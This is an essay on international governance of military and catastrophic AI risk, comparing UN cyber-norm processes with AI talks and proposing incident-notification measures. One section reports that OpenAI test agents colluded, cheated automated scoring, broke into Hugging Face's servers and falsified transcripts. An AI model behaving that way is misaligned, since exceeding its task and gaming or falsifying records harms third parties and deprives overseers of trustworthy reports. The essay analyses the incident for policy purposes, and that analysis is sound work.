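The opponents do not seem to reject human control itself. The resolution quotes a November 2024 statement in which China and the United States affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It also quotes a similar policy of France and the United Kingdom. An American law for fiscal year 2025 keeps that decision with people while allowing AI in early warning, according to Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*. The Assembly's demand goes further than the American and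 Chinese statement, covering the whole command system as well as the final decision. Governments that keep these systems secret may also have disliked the request to publish how they control them.

Some supporters had a different worry, that rules for handling nuclear weapons might seem to legitimize them. Zimbabwe (2025) explained that its vote did not give anyone permission to use nuclear weapons or threaten to use them. China had made a similar argument about the law of war in cyberspace.

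The sponsors also included a paragraph putting the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026. Eight states voted against even that paragraph, and 44 abstained. RSIS regards the resolution as a platform for continuing dialogue. This seems generous, since the resolution created no meeting or working group where states could work out what human control requires in practice. ORF, an Indian think tank, is more cautious in *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) and expects rivalry and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states to limit the resolution's effect.

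The same divide appeared at a UN conference on 4 December 2026, when the 75 countries committed to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on the nine nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine boycotted the conference (Lederer, 2026, *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use*).

### What a veto costs and what a majority can do

The CCW kept Russia and the United States in the talks because nothing could pass without their agreement. The other parties got a shared description of autonomous weapons, which has some value because the states most likely to build such weapons accepted it, but they had to let one delegation delete a phrase that most of them wanted. The sponsors of resolution 80/23 kept the word "demands" over the objections of four permanent members of the Security Council, but no state that would have to carry out the demand voted for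 the resolution.

A majority of states can achieve more on autonomous weapons than on nuclear command. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, so rules that all nine ignore will not change any launch procedures. Many more states can build or buy autonomous weapons. A treaty without Russia and the United States would still govern many armies and might discourage companies from selling them these weapons, although it would do little about the two powers.

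Austria and its co-sponsors have not tested this. They used their majority mostly to encourage the CCW. That was sensible while the expert group was still working, but it is harder to defend after November 2026.

The nuclear case also shows that the great powers can accept in bilateral talks what they vote against at the UN. China and the United States made their statement on human control at a meeting between their presidents. The statement is narrower than resolution 80/23, but it came from two governments that control nuclear weapons.

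### One forum or several?

Separate talks let states send people with the relevant expertise. A lawyer who reviews new weapons may know little about missile warning, and few nuclear planners could discuss their work in a room open to all UN members. Talks on autonomous weapons can also use the CCW, a treaty that the main military powers have already joined. Finally, separation limits the effect of a deadlock. In a single forum that worked by consensus, Russia's objections in November could have held up talks on every part of military AI.

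Because the negotiations are separate, some military uses of AI are covered by neither. If software picks out targets and an officer approves each strike, the system probably doesn't meet the Geneva description of an autonomous weapon, even if the officer has only seconds to decide. States discussed such tools at the June 2026 exchanges on military AI, but the exchanges could not produce rules. Pakistan's objection points to another gap. AI that helps a navy find another country's missile submarines could make that country fear losing its nuclear deterrent, but resolution 80/23 would not apply because the AI is not part of a nuclear command system.

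States also repeat themselves, as in 2025, when the First Committee voted separately on whether international law applies to autonomous weapons and whether it applies to military AI.

Separate meetings are hardest on small delegations. The Geneva experts met for a week in March 2026 and another from 31 August, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* had announced. The exchanges on military AI took three days in June, and the First Committee took most of October. The Review Conference took a week in November, with the conference on the nuclear ban treaty two weeks later. A large foreign ministry can send a different specialist to each meeting, but a small mission may have one diplomat for all of them.

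## Which lessons from cyber carry over to military AI?

States that want rules for military AI can learn from 28 years of UN cyber talks. On paper they have also started much faster.

| Step | Cyber | Military AI |
|---|---|---|
| First resolution | 1998 | 2024 |
| First general expert group | 2004 | None |
| First consensus report | 2010 | None |
| Voluntary norms | 2015 | None |
| First UN talks open to all states | 2019 | 2026 |
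| Agreement on a permanent forum | 2025 | None |

The next step for military AI is the "structured dialogue" that the First Committee approved in October 2026.

UN talks open to every state began 21 years after the first resolution on cyber, but only two years after the first on military AI. The sponsors of the AI resolutions could reuse formats and legal language from the cyber process. Experts did not agree until 2013 that international law applies to cyber operations, while the first AI resolution already included a statement that it applies to military AI.

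The speed is weaker evidence of agreement. The 1998 cyber resolution passed without a vote, whereas Russia and the United States have both voted against UN talks on military AI. The first cyber OEWG also negotiated a consensus report, while the open AI exchanges lasted three days and required no agreement. They were more like the private meeting on information security in Geneva in August 1999, less than a year after the first cyber resolution. The first consensus report on cyber came 11 years after that meeting.

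The starting date is also debatable. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for about 13 years, and their expert group adopted its latest report on 4 September 2026. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an EJIL: Talk! commentary on the result, is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?". Counting from the start of those talks, AI is not ahead of cyber, which had one three-page consensus report 13 years after its first resolution.

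### How similar are the technologies?

*From Cyberspace to AI* (Lopez Conte, 2026), a UNIDIR study, examines lessons from ICT security for talks on military AI, including lessons on cooperation, accountability and confidence-building. How far these lessons apply depends partly on how similar the two technologies are.

Cyber tools and AI are both dual-use, and civilians use them far more than armies do. Cyber negotiators mostly responded by writing rules about conduct. Norm (f), for example, concerns damage to a power station, whatever program causes it. In the Secretary-General's 2025 report to the UN General Assembly, states asked for a similar approach to AI, based on how armed forces apply it rather than on the technology itself. This lesson carries over well, because a ban on the technology would also affect hospitals and schools.

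Cyber attackers usually hide their identity. After a missile strike, other governments often know whose missile it was, but they can't see what software contributed to the decision. In one respect, this makes military AI harder to check from outside. Polish investigators could study the malware from the December 2025 attack and trace the attackers' servers. After an air strike that relied on AI, the victims have the wreckage, but the attacking army has the model, the logs and the record of what the officer saw on the screen.

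The Dutch government launched GC REAIM, an expert commission, in 2023. Its *Submission of the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence* notes that many states are reluctant to open their military technology to international scrutiny.

Verification is hard in both fields. A remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one may look identical and differ only in software, which an army can replace overnight, so an inspector cannot be sure what a drone will run the next day. Participants in Geneva in 1999 had similar doubts about arms control for cyber, and later negotiators settled for voluntary norms. GC REAIM thinks there may be room for monitoring and enforcement modelled on successful arms control agreements, but its submission offered no concrete proposals. Unless negotiators find something outsiders can observe, AI norms will probably restrain states about as weakly as the cyber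 norms have.

Private companies matter more in military AI than in cyber because they also build much of the capability. In cyber, they own many of the networks under attack and often help identify the attackers. The Belfer Center (2025), a research centre at Harvard, notes that Google, Meta and OpenAI at first banned military use of their models and later removed the restriction. Diplomats who negotiated without these companies would know little about how the systems work.

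In the UN cyber talks, a single state can still exclude a company or research institute from the formal meetings. The sponsors of the AI exchanges avoided this problem, since the paragraph on participants that UNODA quotes from resolution 80/58 gives no state a right to object. They would do well to put the same wording in the resolution that creates any longer process, because once a group works by consensus, a state that wants to keep the power to exclude can block its removal.

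The gap between strong and weak states is probably wider in AI than in cyber, where dozens of countries may have offensive capabilities. According to the Belfer Center, the cost of staff, computing and data, together with export controls on advanced hardware, makes building national AI models prohibitive for smaller states. They can license models instead, but Argüello (2026), of the NPSGlobal Foundation, warns that military AI can reinforce dependence on private providers.

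In cyber, the promise of training and equipment gave poorer states a reason to accept the norms. The same offer is more delicate for military AI, because helping a country build a targeting system may alarm its neighbours in a way that helping it defend its power grid does not. Advice on buying AI is closer to the help offered in cyber. Argüello, in *Executive Summary*, recommends vetting suppliers and choosing systems that governments can audit, and suggests five questions to ask before signing a military AI contract.

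### Rules for a state's own systems

Much of the work on military AI concerns what a state does at home, often years before a conflict, whereas the cyber norms that restrain states concern what they do to one another. The Kingdom of the Netherlands, one of the two sponsors, asks states in its *National contribution to SG report* (2025) to test whether their systems work as designed in the conditions where they will be used, and to train the people who will operate them. It also argues that more human control does not necessarily make AI more responsible, and that states should decide case by case how much they need. Persi Paoli and Afina (2025) call a defence establishment's internal procedures "tactical governance", as distinct from international law and arms control treaties.

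Foreign governments would find it hard to tell whether a state was following rules on testing military AI. A state can protest when its power grid is attacked, but if an army tests its target-recognition software only on summer footage, no one is harmed until the software fails in the snow, and even then outsiders may not learn why. Public accusation, the main way states uphold the cyber norms, would therefore seldom work.

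The cyber evidence is more encouraging for norms that require states to act, since Pawlak and Rupp found more EU measures that matched the cyber norms' positive duties than their restraints. Armies have their own reasons to test AI, because a drone that misidentifies vehicles may attack its own side. Norms on testing may therefore be among the easier ones for governments to carry out, although some governments would have done the testing without them. GC REAIM's members have discussed a committee or consortium that could issue guidelines on testing, which would at least give states a common standard. However, an army has a weaker incentive to fix an error that endangers only foreign civilians.

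### What is there to trade?

Russia sponsored the cyber resolution for years and wanted a treaty, but on military AI it has voted against the talks and opposes binding measures. The usual explanation of its cyber policy, that it wanted to restrain a technology in which the United States was ahead, does not easily explain its opposition here. Russia may believe that its experience with drones in Ukraine gives it an advantage, or it may expect Western governments to write the rules, which is close to its public complaint.

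Both camps in the cyber talks wanted something, which made compromises like the one in 2010 possible. On military AI, Russia and the Trump administration mainly want the UN to do little, and under a consensus rule they could get that without giving anything in return. This weakens the analogy more than any difference between the technologies does.

States can change their positions. The United States was once the only country to oppose the cyber resolution but later co-sponsored it. The shift came under a new president, though, and the format of the talks probably had little to do with it.

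China may be easier to bargain with. The Secretary-General's report includes a call to avoid discriminatory export controls, and China has its own First Committee resolution on that subject. Western governments could in principle offer some concessions on export controls in exchange for stronger norms, though they would be very reluctant to do so for the most advanced chips.

### Which format should come next?

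States have not settled what the structured dialogue should lead to. They could set up a GGE or an OEWG, keep talking without negotiating, or try to write a treaty.

#### An expert group

A small group of governmental experts (GGE) would probably be the quickest way to get careful text. Twenty experts wrote the 11 cyber norms in four weeks of meetings, and four of the six cyber GGEs agreed on reports. For military AI, a GGE could bring together engineers and military lawyers from the states that use it most.

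Some states told the Secretary-General that the existing CCW group was the best forum for military AI. Others replied that its mandate is too specific and its membership is not universal. The membership objection applies even more strongly to a new group of 25. In the second OEWG, Cuba and Iran were still complaining about how the 2015 norms came about. The 2017 failure also shows that a small group does not help much when the major powers disagree on substance.

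#### An open-ended group

Several states proposed a dedicated process such as an OEWG. This would answer the complaint about exclusion and give governments new to the subject time to form a view. Dominioni and Persi Paoli list a step-by-step approach among the conditions that helped the second cyber OEWG reach consensus. They found that the group made some of its most concrete progress on confidence-building measures.

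An OEWG could also make up for a weakness of the REAIM summits, which have not yet produced institutions that could sustain the work, according to HCSS.

The drawback of this route is the consensus rule. The cyber group lost its checklist for the norms under that rule, and Digital Watch reported that many delegations were disappointed. The Secretary-General's report includes the view that any UN process on military AI should also be guided by consensus. Only participants can block a text, so if the United States boycotted an OEWG, the group might agree more easily on a text that mattered less.

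#### More dialogue

The sponsors have chosen dialogue for now. The Dutch government argues that rules must be flexible enough to keep up with changes in technology and on the battlefield, and that states first need a shared understanding of the subject. Dialogue is also about as much as some governments will accept. Cheyenne Ong, an analyst at Singapore's defence ministry, describes the negotiations over the 2026 exchanges in *The UN's (In)formal Exchanges on Military AI* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). Delegations asked what kind of meeting they were agreeing to, and someone suggested a series of webinars. Some delegations wanted confirmation that the exchanges would not prejudge their national positions.

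The advantage of this format is that no state can veto the result. Informal talks on cyber have a mixed record. The written replies after 1998 achieved little, but side events during the second OEWG helped governments work out their positions on international law.

Ong would also use large defence conferences such as the Shangri-La Dialogue, where countries launched an initiative on protecting underwater infrastructure in May 2026. Ong thinks the UN's disarmament tradition of restricting and regulating puts off defence ministries that want to adopt AI quickly. The cyber talks support part of this argument, because the diplomats involved had weak links to the people who run operations. But Ong expects defence conferences to work best among like-minded ministries, while the accidents most likely to start a war are between adversaries.

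#### A treaty

The case for a treaty begins with the poor record of voluntary norms in restraining attacks. In November 2026, António Guterres urged the CCW Review Conference to move towards a binding instrument on autonomous weapons with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to Deen.

Stop Killer Robots (2026) pointed out in August that the convention offers a way to start negotiations without consensus. Under Article 8, states can propose a new protocol in writing. If a majority of the parties (at least 65) agree, the UN convenes a negotiating conference that every state may attend. The majority that lost in November could use this route, but it cannot make Russia or the United States accept the result. A protocol on weapons might also leave out software that only advises commanders.

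States never agreed on a treaty about their own conduct in cyberspace, so the cyber talks provide no direct evidence of how well a treaty would work. The cyber norms are weak, but that does not prove a treaty would work better, because outsiders would have just as much trouble checking compliance. GC REAIM also calls binding regimes "challenging" for general-purpose technologies, so a treaty on autonomous weapons looks more feasible than one on all of military AI.

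On this evidence, the sponsors are probably right to continue the dialogue, provided they use it to prepare specific texts that the Assembly can adopt by vote. An OEWG will make more sense once Russia or the United States wants something from it. The drawback of waiting is that armed forces are already using AI to help choose targets.

### Redrafting the contact directory

The cyber directory of contact points is a good candidate for copying because so many states joined it. By July 2025 it had more than 115 members, and the OEWG had also agreed on eight global confidence-building measures, according to Digital Watch's *Opening of the session* (2025).

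Experts in industry, universities and government appeared to agree on the importance of such measures for military AI, according to a Lawfare article written after the first REAIM summit and the American declaration of 2023. GC REAIM's members have discussed an "Autonomous Incidents Agreement" to reduce the risk of miscalculation between autonomous systems.

Suppose an armed patrol drone fires at night on a neighbouring country's coastguard boat, because its software has classified the boat as an attacker. No officer ordered the shot. Other drones of the same type are still in the air, and the neighbour's navy has to decide quickly whether an attack has begun. A version of the cyber measure for this case might read:

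> If a state has reason to believe that its AI-enabled military system has acted contrary to its commanders' intentions and has harmed or endangered another state, it should promptly notify the other state's contact point and say whether it has stopped the system and similar ones. Notification is not an admission of wrongdoing and does not reduce the notifying state's responsibility under international law.

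The practical details would have to change too.

| | Cyber directory | Military AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts | Diplomats and technical specialists | A military duty officer available at all hours, with a diplomat as backup |
| Who calls first | Usually the state under attack | The state whose system failed, if it knows |
| Message | What happened and what help the sender needs | Where the system acted, whether anyone ordered it, and whether it has stopped |
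| Reply | Confirms receipt without accepting the claim | The same, plus whether forces are holding fire |

The list of contacts, the standard message and the principle that a reply concedes nothing all transfer easily. Attribution is a much smaller problem than in cyber, because the neighbour may well know whose drone it was and does not have to trace an attack through hijacked routers. The measure also requires little trust. Argüello points out that cooperation on nuclear risks has often rested on shared security interests rather than trust, and here both governments want to avoid a war started by a software error.

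The duty to contact the other government first is harder to carry over to military AI. The victim of a cyber incident asks another government for help, but a government whose drone malfunctions would have to report its own failure and reveal a weakness that an enemy might exploit. Many governments would stay silent unless the danger of escalation was obvious.

The neighbour might not believe the call, either, because a government that had attacked on purpose could send the same message and blame the software. But the neighbour could see whether the remaining drones turned back, which is why the redraft calls on the owner to stop similar systems.

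The duty officer may not know what happened. If a private company maintains the software, the army might need the company's engineers to read the logs, which could take days. The first message should therefore cover only what the officer can confirm at once, and a later message should explain the cause. Governments could require suppliers to help with such investigations in their contracts.

Defining an incident would cause more trouble. In the coastguard case nobody approved the shot, but more often software may recommend a target and an officer may approve it within seconds. If the target turns out to be a school bus, the army can call the strike a human mistake and say that its AI system did nothing contrary to its commanders' intentions. Negotiators could widen the wording to cover any serious incident in which AI contributed to the decision, but armed forces would resist reporting so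 much about how they choose targets.

The measure would be most useful in a crisis between states that are not yet at war, since states already fighting are unlikely to report errors to each other. Neighbouring states could set up their own version without waiting for a UN agreement, and the Secretary-General has encouraged states to develop confidence-building measures for AI at the regional level.

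## Could the same route handle catastrophic AI risk?

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk of very large-scale harm from AI, whether through misuse, system failure or developers losing control of a system. Much of this risk comes from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell their models mainly to civilian customers, but the Dutch and Korean resolutions in the First Committee cover only military AI.

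### Where does a dangerous civilian system belong?

In August 2025, the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which set up two bodies that deal only with non-military AI and don't negotiate rules. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts who assess the evidence on AI's risks and benefits. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting where governments, companies and others discuss policy.

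The division between military and non-military AI covers every use, but a model can be dangerous before anyone has decided how to use it. Suppose a company discovers in testing that its new model can guide a beginner through making a deadly virus. The panel could describe the danger in its next report, and governments could discuss it at the next Dialogue. If an army later bought the model to plan supply convoys, the First Committee's resolution would apply to the army's system. But no UN body would be negotiating whether the company may train such a model, or what it must do before releasing it.

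The Global Mechanism on ICT security can discuss AI as a threat to computer networks, but states have asked it not to duplicate the talks on AI governance. UNIDIR's new forum deals with military uses of AI.

Sponsors have so far kept military and civilian AI separate, probably because a narrower text is easier to pass. The Charter does not require this and lets the Assembly discuss almost anything, so a sponsor could submit a First Committee draft next October on AI accidents that cross borders, whoever owns the system.

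### The divided vote of November 2026

Even a narrow text can split the membership. In late November 2026 Russia brought a resolution on the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue to the Second Committee, the General Assembly's economic committee. According to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the resolution, which excludes military uses. It takes stock of the two bodies' first year and affirms a central coordinating role for the UN, according to RAPSI's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026). It also stresses technology transfer, the digital divide and "digital sovereignty", roughly a state's control over the technology it depends on.

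The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which relies on a UN press release. The Russian reports give 42 abstentions. The United States objected that the text favoured particular technologies. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said the draft was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before states had discussed the substance there. Canada, Australia and New Zealand objected mainly on procedural grounds. Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secure funding to take part meaningfully in the second Dialogue.

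Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said some opponents did not want the text to give priority to helping developing countries or to express concern about a few companies and states controlling the technology. He may be right about some of the 57, but Russia had also introduced the draft with few partners and despite open warnings about duplication.

The states that spoke mostly argued about development and procedure, so the vote is better evidence of how little trust there is between states than of their views on catastrophic risk. The Assembly had adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote, but 15 months later states could not agree on a text reviewing the bodies it created. The draft goes to the plenary in December, where a simple majority is probably enough because the subject is development. A resolution on catastrophic risk might well count as a peace and security question and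 need two thirds of those voting, which a vote of 79 to 57 would not reach.

### How long can the world wait for norms?

The cyber norms came 17 years after the first resolution. At that pace, norms on military AI would arrive in 2041. That forecast is too pessimistic, because most of the delay on cyber was political and the sponsors of the AI resolutions have started faster. But even at three times that pace, voluntary norms would not arrive until around 2030, and they would cover only military systems.

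AI develops faster than the UN writes norms. In November 2026 a Microsoft executive, Frederick Humphries, told the Security Council that the median time between the discovery of a security weakness and a working attack had fallen below 24 hours (EconoTimes). Powerful models also spread quickly. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described some Chinese models as 80 or 90 per cent as powerful as American ones, lacking safeguards and available anywhere in the world (Brown 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). He did not explain the estimate, and it suits an American official. If it is even roughly right, a norm that took ten years to write would apply to many more developers than the few that prompted it.

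### Rules for companies

States wrote the cyber norms to govern their own conduct, so a company that trains a dangerous model does not break any of them. Governments could agree on a UN norm to regulate their AI developers, much as they agreed in norm (i) to take reasonable steps to secure the supply chain, but each government would then need the domestic powers to regulate them.

The United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, has taken a light approach. Bessent told the news site Axios, Brown reported, that the government's reviews of new models were voluntary, but that the administration reserved the right to intervene if a company pressed ahead despite safety concerns. He replied "Well, then they should slow down" when he heard that AI executives were warning they might lose control of their models.

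Norms could still be of some use. The EU has done more to implement the cyber norms' positive duties than their restraints, and a norm asking governments to require safety tests and incident reports would be a positive duty. But such a norm would do little about a government that preferred to leave the decision to the companies.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a useful test because outsiders examined it from inside the company responsible. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) traces how the attack began. It is by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

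On 8 July OpenAI began testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. It had unintentionally given some of them impossible tasks. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages and began looking for ways to cheat the automatic scoring. Around 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked. They had broken into its servers by the afternoon of 11 July, less than three days after the first message. The agents' recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, and joined in anyway.

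No government or OpenAI employee ordered the attack, which makes it different from almost everything the cyber negotiators had in mind. They were thinking of states attacking each other, sometimes through criminals.

#### What the investigators could check

Wijk and colleagues spent six days in total at OpenAI and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of agents' actions. They took no payment. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. The agreed scope left out earlier incidents during training and a later breach of OpenAI's own systems. They had this access because OpenAI granted it, and no international inspector had a right to any of it.

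The investigation also exposed a problem that cyber negotiators did not face. About 7 per cent of the evaluated transcripts contained small falsifications by the agents, which had found ways to make one command look like another. The falsifications seem to have been aimed at the automatic scorer rather than at human investigators, and nothing suggests that they changed the overall account. But an inspector who checks compliance by reading a system's logs would have to ask whether the system had altered them.

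METR has since called for independent investigations of such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what investigators would have to establish, including which safeguards were active and whether a particular part of the training had encouraged the misbehaviour. METR accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months and suggests publishing basic facts sooner. An international agreement could copy this procedure, but American and Chinese companies are unlikely to welcome inspectors from each other's countries.

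#### Learning from the first failure

Governments have upheld the cyber norms only after the damage was done. After NotPetya, for example, they blamed and sanctioned Russia and could hope that it would behave better next time. Blame and sanctions do not deter software, though they might make the company that runs it more careful. Responding afterwards would also be too late if the first serious failure killed a very large number of people.

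The attack on Hugging Face caused no harm on that scale, so governments still have a chance to learn from it. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called it "a major warning shot" that might also be the last. That is a guess about future systems, but if it is right, rules that improve through repeated violations and responses are unsuitable for this risk.

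### If the agents had hit a power grid abroad

Hugging Face and OpenAI are both based in the United States, so the break-in was largely a matter for American law. Suppose the agents had instead searched for clues on the servers of a hosting company in another country, and those servers also helped run a regional power grid. Suppose the agents had then accidentally disrupted the software, leaving half a million people without electricity for a night.

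The intrusion into Australia's health statistics was a milder version of this. It happened in June 2026 during an internal exercise at OpenAI, which said it had no evidence that its model had reached any patient records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Norm (f), the norm against damaging critical infrastructure, would not cover the blackout. The American government neither carried out the attack nor knowingly supported it, and nobody intended the damage. Norm (c), on the misuse of a state's territory, also requires knowledge, which the American government would lack at first. Once the victim's government had notified Washington, the United States would be expected to take reasonable steps. Any government would also find it harder to plead ignorance about a second accident of the same kind, at least if it had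 done nothing about the first.

Norm (h) fits best, because under it the victim could ask the United States to help and to stop the activity. The American authorities could do so fairly easily by contacting the company. A government that wanted to help would be unlikely to refuse because the norm refers to "malicious" activity, though a lawyer might object that software has no malice. Under norm (j), on reporting software vulnerabilities, the company should also tell the victim which weaknesses its agents had found.

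Norm (b) might matter most in the first hours of an attack. Hundreds of agents attacking a grid from American servers could easily look like an operation by the American military, especially to a rival. Under the norm, the victim should weigh all the relevant information before assigning blame. The norm does not require the United States to volunteer that information, and none of the 11 norms calls for governments to make developers contain their systems during tests.

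The victim would have few legal remedies against the United States. A state is generally responsible for a private company's conduct only in limited cases, such as when the state directs it. The victim could argue that the United States had breached a duty of due diligence, but the United States does not accept that duty as established law.

The victim could take the matter to several UN bodies.

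| Body | How the incident could reach it | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Security Council | Any UN member or the Secretary-General can bring it to the Council's attention | Hold a meeting, investigate, recommend a settlement or order measures |
| General Assembly | A majority of members can call an emergency special session if a veto blocks the Council | Recommend measures |
| First Committee | Any state can table a draft when the committee meets in October | Recommend rules for the future |
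| Global Mechanism | Any state can raise it at the next meeting | Discuss it and, by consensus, recommend steps |
| Scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Through the panel's next report or the next yearly meeting | Assess the evidence and exchange views |

The Security Council could meet within a day. The United States could not veto the meeting, because putting an item on the agenda is a procedural decision that needs only nine votes, but it could veto any order to its companies. It is less clear whether the United States could veto an investigation under Article 34 of the Charter. That article is in the chapter on peaceful settlement, under which a party to a dispute is supposed to abstain from voting, but permanent members have seldom followed that rule in recent decades.

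None of these bodies could stop the agents. The directory of contact points from the cyber talks would be more useful that night than any of the meetings, provided the American official who answered knew whom to call at the company.

### Binding rules on the model of resolution 1540

The Security Council could try to fill the gap by making rules for all states, as it did for weapons of mass destruction in resolution 1540. President George W. Bush asked for such a resolution in September 2003. Early the next year, investigators exposed the network through which the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had sold nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. The permanent members negotiated a draft among themselves for months before showing it to the elected members. The Council held an open debate, then adopted the resolution unanimously on 28 April 2004 under Chapter VII of the Charter.

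The Council ordered all states not to support non-state actors, such as terrorists and smugglers, that try to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also outlaw such attempts, secure dangerous materials and control their export. A committee of the Council collects reports on what each state has done and helps match states that need assistance with those that offer it. The resolution contains no penalties for states that do not comply.

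Many governments supported the aim but not the method. India, which was not on the Council, objected to the Council taking on the power to make laws and treaties for the whole world. Pakistan raised similar doubts and then voted in favour. Their complaint is serious because states normally choose which treaties to join, and here 15 of them had imposed permanent duties on about 190, with five of the 15 able to block any later change. The sponsors replied that existing treaties left a gap on terrorists and that negotiating a new one would take too long. Supporters of Council rules on AI could make the same argument about speed, since the Council took seven months from Bush's speech to the vote.

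An AI version might order every state to make developers test their most capable models, protect them from theft and report serious accidents. It would reach private companies through national law, which the cyber norms do only weakly. It would also apply regardless of the distinction between military and civilian systems that limits the Assembly's current texts.

But the politics would be very different from 2004. The permanent members then were mostly telling other countries to control smugglers and terrorists. The leading AI developers are American and Chinese companies, so the United States and China would impose the heaviest duties on their own industries. This weakens the complaint that a few states would legislate for the rest, since most states have no such companies to regulate, but it also makes a veto more likely. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Donald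 Trump opposed global regulation that he said could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

The 2004 drafters also had treaties banning chemical and biological weapons. No treaty defines which AI models are too dangerous to build, and the same model might help a scientist design a vaccine and someone else design a virus.

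A rule limited to keeping the most dangerous models away from terrorists would have better prospects. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports that, after the Beijing summit of May 2026, Bessent said the US and China would "set up a protocol" on practices to keep such models from non-state actors. But some developers publish their models for anyone to download and adapt, and nobody can recall the copies afterwards. Poorer countries value these models because they reduce dependence on foreign companies, so a ban on publishing the most capable ones would revive the complaint of 2004 in a stronger form.

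Resolution 1540 already covers one of the worst cases, because it obliges every state to outlaw private work on biological weapons, whether or not AI is involved.

### The US–China alert channel

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have moved faster in direct talks than in the UN. In May 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI. On 20 September, in talks before Xi's visit to Washington, the United States proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky 2026, *Bessent*). Six days later, both governments said they would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold an AI dialogue in November (Wu 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*).

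It is unclear how much they had settled. A week after the announcement, Bessent said in the Axios interview that he still planned to propose a notification process and thought China would accept it. By mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents it would cover or what the other side should do after a warning. According to EconoTimes's summary of his article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria, one side could still mistake a technical accident for an attack.

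The threshold is hard to set. Bessent gave the example of Kimi, a Chinese model that had sent sensitive Chinese data to the American company Anthropic. China would probably want to hear about that at once, but the United States might not consider it an emergency. The attack on Hugging Face involved two American companies, so American officials might have seen no reason to call Beijing. The 2015 pledge on commercial spying failed largely because the two governments understood "national security" differently, and they could also disagree about what counts as a "serious incident".

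A warning would also depend on the developer noticing the problem and telling its own government in time. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that both countries need agencies able to evaluate models, define thresholds and act on what they learn. Without them, in its view, the leaders will have created a channel with no process behind it. Turnover of senior officials every four years makes this harder in the United States.

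Despite these gaps, the channel would suit a fast accident better than anything in the UN. It covers incidents involving either country's models, whether or not the models are military, and it needs agreement between only two governments. It doesn't help the country with the blackout unless Washington also calls that government. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told Sedensky that other countries might follow the precedent. The UN could help by adding AI incidents to its existing contact directory.

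The November summit brought two more promises. RIA Novosti's *Трамп сообщил о договоренности с Си Цзиньпином о мерах безопасности в ИИ* (2026) reports that Trump said he and Xi had agreed to work out joint safety measures. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. If this account is accurate, the leaders went beyond the 2024 statement by China and the United States on nuclear weapons. But it is one side's oral summary, and Bessent referred at one point to "any military decisions" and at another only to major operations.

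Trump was therefore willing to accept safety measures with China in the same week that he rejected global rules. The two positions are compatible because a bilateral deal lets the United States choose its obligations and drop them if China cheats, while in the UN it would have to bargain with many governments that have no advanced AI to restrain.

### A treaty

Unlike norms or an alert channel, a treaty could oblige governments to license developers, set limits on the most dangerous research and give inspectors a legal right to the kind of access that OpenAI granted voluntarily. The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that states can accept international inspections of private industry, but it took more than a decade to negotiate. Inspectors at a chemical plant can also take samples, while there is no comparably simple test for whether a company has trained a forbidden model.

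Willing states could start without the others, as they did with cluster munitions, but this would work less well for AI than for most weapons. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the United States would still restrain many armies, but a treaty on the most capable AI models without the United States or China would leave out most of the developers building them. Even a short agreement between those two countries would do more to reduce catastrophic risk than a long one among 150 others.

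### Can norms prepare the way for binding rules?

Defenders of the UN route can reply that nobody expects norms to be enough on their own. Governments often agree on principles first and turn them into law later. In 1963 the General Assembly adopted a declaration of principles on outer space without dissent, and a binding treaty with much of the same content opened for signature just over three years later. A norm on reporting AI accidents could likewise give negotiators agreed language and give officials some practice with reporting.

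Space is an encouraging example because the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted the treaty. Eleven years after the cyber norms, states have no treaty on their own conduct in cyberspace and are still arguing about whether they need one. Voluntary norms can even delay a treaty, since governments that oppose binding rules can say that states should carry out the existing norms first. Western states have argued along these lines in the cyber talks. Norms seem to lead to law sooner when the leading powers already want it, and so far there is little sign that the United States wants binding law on catastrophic AI risk.

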